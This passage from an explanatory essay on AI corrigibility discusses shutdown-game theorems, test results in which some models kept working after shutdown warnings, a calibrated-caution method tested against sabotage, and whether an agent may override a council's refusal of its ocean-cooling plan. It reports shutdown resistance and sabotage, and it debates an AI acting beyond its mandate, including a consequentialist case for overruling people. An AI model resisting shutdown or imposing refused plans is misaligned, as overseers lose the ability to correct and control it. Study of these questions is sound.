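The agent does better by ignoring her once she is wrong more than 37.5 percent of the time. A council that can't judge the plan at all would be wrong half the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that an agent that is very unsure what people want will defer so much that it is hardly useful.

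The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it stayed on will reliably try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button. Developers could try to train an agent to object to the act of tampering, and the theorem would not apply to such an agent.

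Thorstad doubts that the evidence so far shows a serious problem. In one test, three of 13 models kept solving maths problems in 88 to 95 percent of attempts after a shutdown warning. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent or less for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models completely stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. These models are now old, and nothing important depended on whether they stopped. But Thorstad also argues that some technical remedies make agents considerably less useful, so people should know how large the problem is before they adopt them.

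Even a perfectly corrigible agent leaves people with difficult judgements. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent from a submissive one, which would obey a thief as readily as the council, so somebody has to define who may give orders. People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can stop the agent, and stopping isn't always safe, as in Naiff and Goel's example of a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend.

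### Adjusting caution from experience

A rule that is too strict wastes benefits, and one that is too lax allows harm. In May 2026, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed a way to set the level of caution $\lambda$ automatically:

1. A capable model proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
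2. Weaker models score every action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's.
3. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus $\lambda$ times the penalty.
4. It observes the loss $\ell_t$, which ranges from 0 for no harm to 1, and updates its caution:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that people will accept and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.1$, a full loss raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 safe steps to cancel one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that after $n$ steps

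$$\text{average loss}\le\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the initial caution and $\bar\lambda$ is a level at which the system always chooses the fallback. If these are 0 and 1, the bound is 16 percent after 100 steps and 6.1 percent after 1,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

They tested the method on a text adventure game in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others.

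| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No caution | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

Moderate caution did not reduce the reward here, but the strictest target reduced it by about a quarter. In a separate coding test, the method also kept a model's sabotage close to the chosen rate, though the model solved fewer problems.

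The guarantee assumes that the fallback is harmless, that people can observe each loss, and that the weaker models' scores distinguish every other action from the fallback. The observations can be somewhat noisy or delayed. The method suits an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, such as which repairs to carry out on a power grid. It wouldn't help the council with the cooling plan, which is a single decision with no harmless fallback. Overman and Bayati also say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious in response to harm that has already happened, which is too late if the first harm is permanent.

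### Benefits that people have refused

Suppose the council rejects the cooling plan, but the agent knows it would work and sends the ships anyway. People would then receive a benefit they had refused, and the question is whether the agent had any right to impose it.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) brings together several arguments that the agent had no legitimate authority. The philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that someone should be the boss because she is the expert. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if he never uses it. By that standard, a perfectly kind agent would still dominate people who couldn't effectively challenge its decisions. John Rawls required governments to justify their power with reasons that citizens can follow, and the agent can't offer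 the council such reasons for its doses.

Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to the agent. He thinks an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, even if they don't understand its reasoning. But they must be able to judge its performance for themselves, and Rost argues that a very large capability gap threatens their ability to do so.

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, argues that greater capability should not give an agent the authority to decide. An agent may predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer, but the project's owners are accountable for the costs, risks and obligations, so they should make it. He calls this an opinion and is writing about software, but the argument applies to governments too. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that even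 a correct decision by an AI loses legitimacy without due process.

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can reply that refusing a large benefit also harms people. If a plan would prevent 100,000 deaths a year and people take five years to accept it, half a million people die because of the delay. Many of them may be children or foreigners who had no say in the refusal. Governments already overrule individuals to protect others, as when they quarantine people with dangerous infections.

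A consequentialist can also count autonomy as part of well-being. If the cooling plan benefits people by 6 and overruling them harms them by 4, imposing it still leaves them better off by 2. On this view, a large enough benefit always justifies overruling people. Defenders of autonomy disagree because they treat a refusal as a limit on what anyone may do, not as a harm to weigh against the benefits.

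A refusal can also be evidence about what humans value. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent certain of its goal will see human intervention only as a hindrance, but accepts that this changes if interventions carry information that could correct the agent. The council may have refused because of something missing from the agent's picture of human values.

The consequentialist reply is strong if everyone knows the benefit is real, but here only the agent could know. In practice, permission to impose real benefits would be permission to impose whatever the agent called a benefit. Suppose granting this permission gains 10 if the agent has good aims and loses 1,000 if it has bad ones. The council should then refuse unless the chance of bad aims is below about 1 percent, even if it cares only about results.

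Refusing a benefit would do less harm if each person could accept or refuse it separately. An agent can offer a vaccine only to those who want it, although people who decline it may still infect others. It can't cool the ocean only for those who agree. The council must overrule either the fishing communities, by approving the plan, or the people who would suffer from the heat, by rejecting it. Both groups can campaign to replace the council's members at the next election, but they couldn't vote out an agent that had sent the ships on its own authority.
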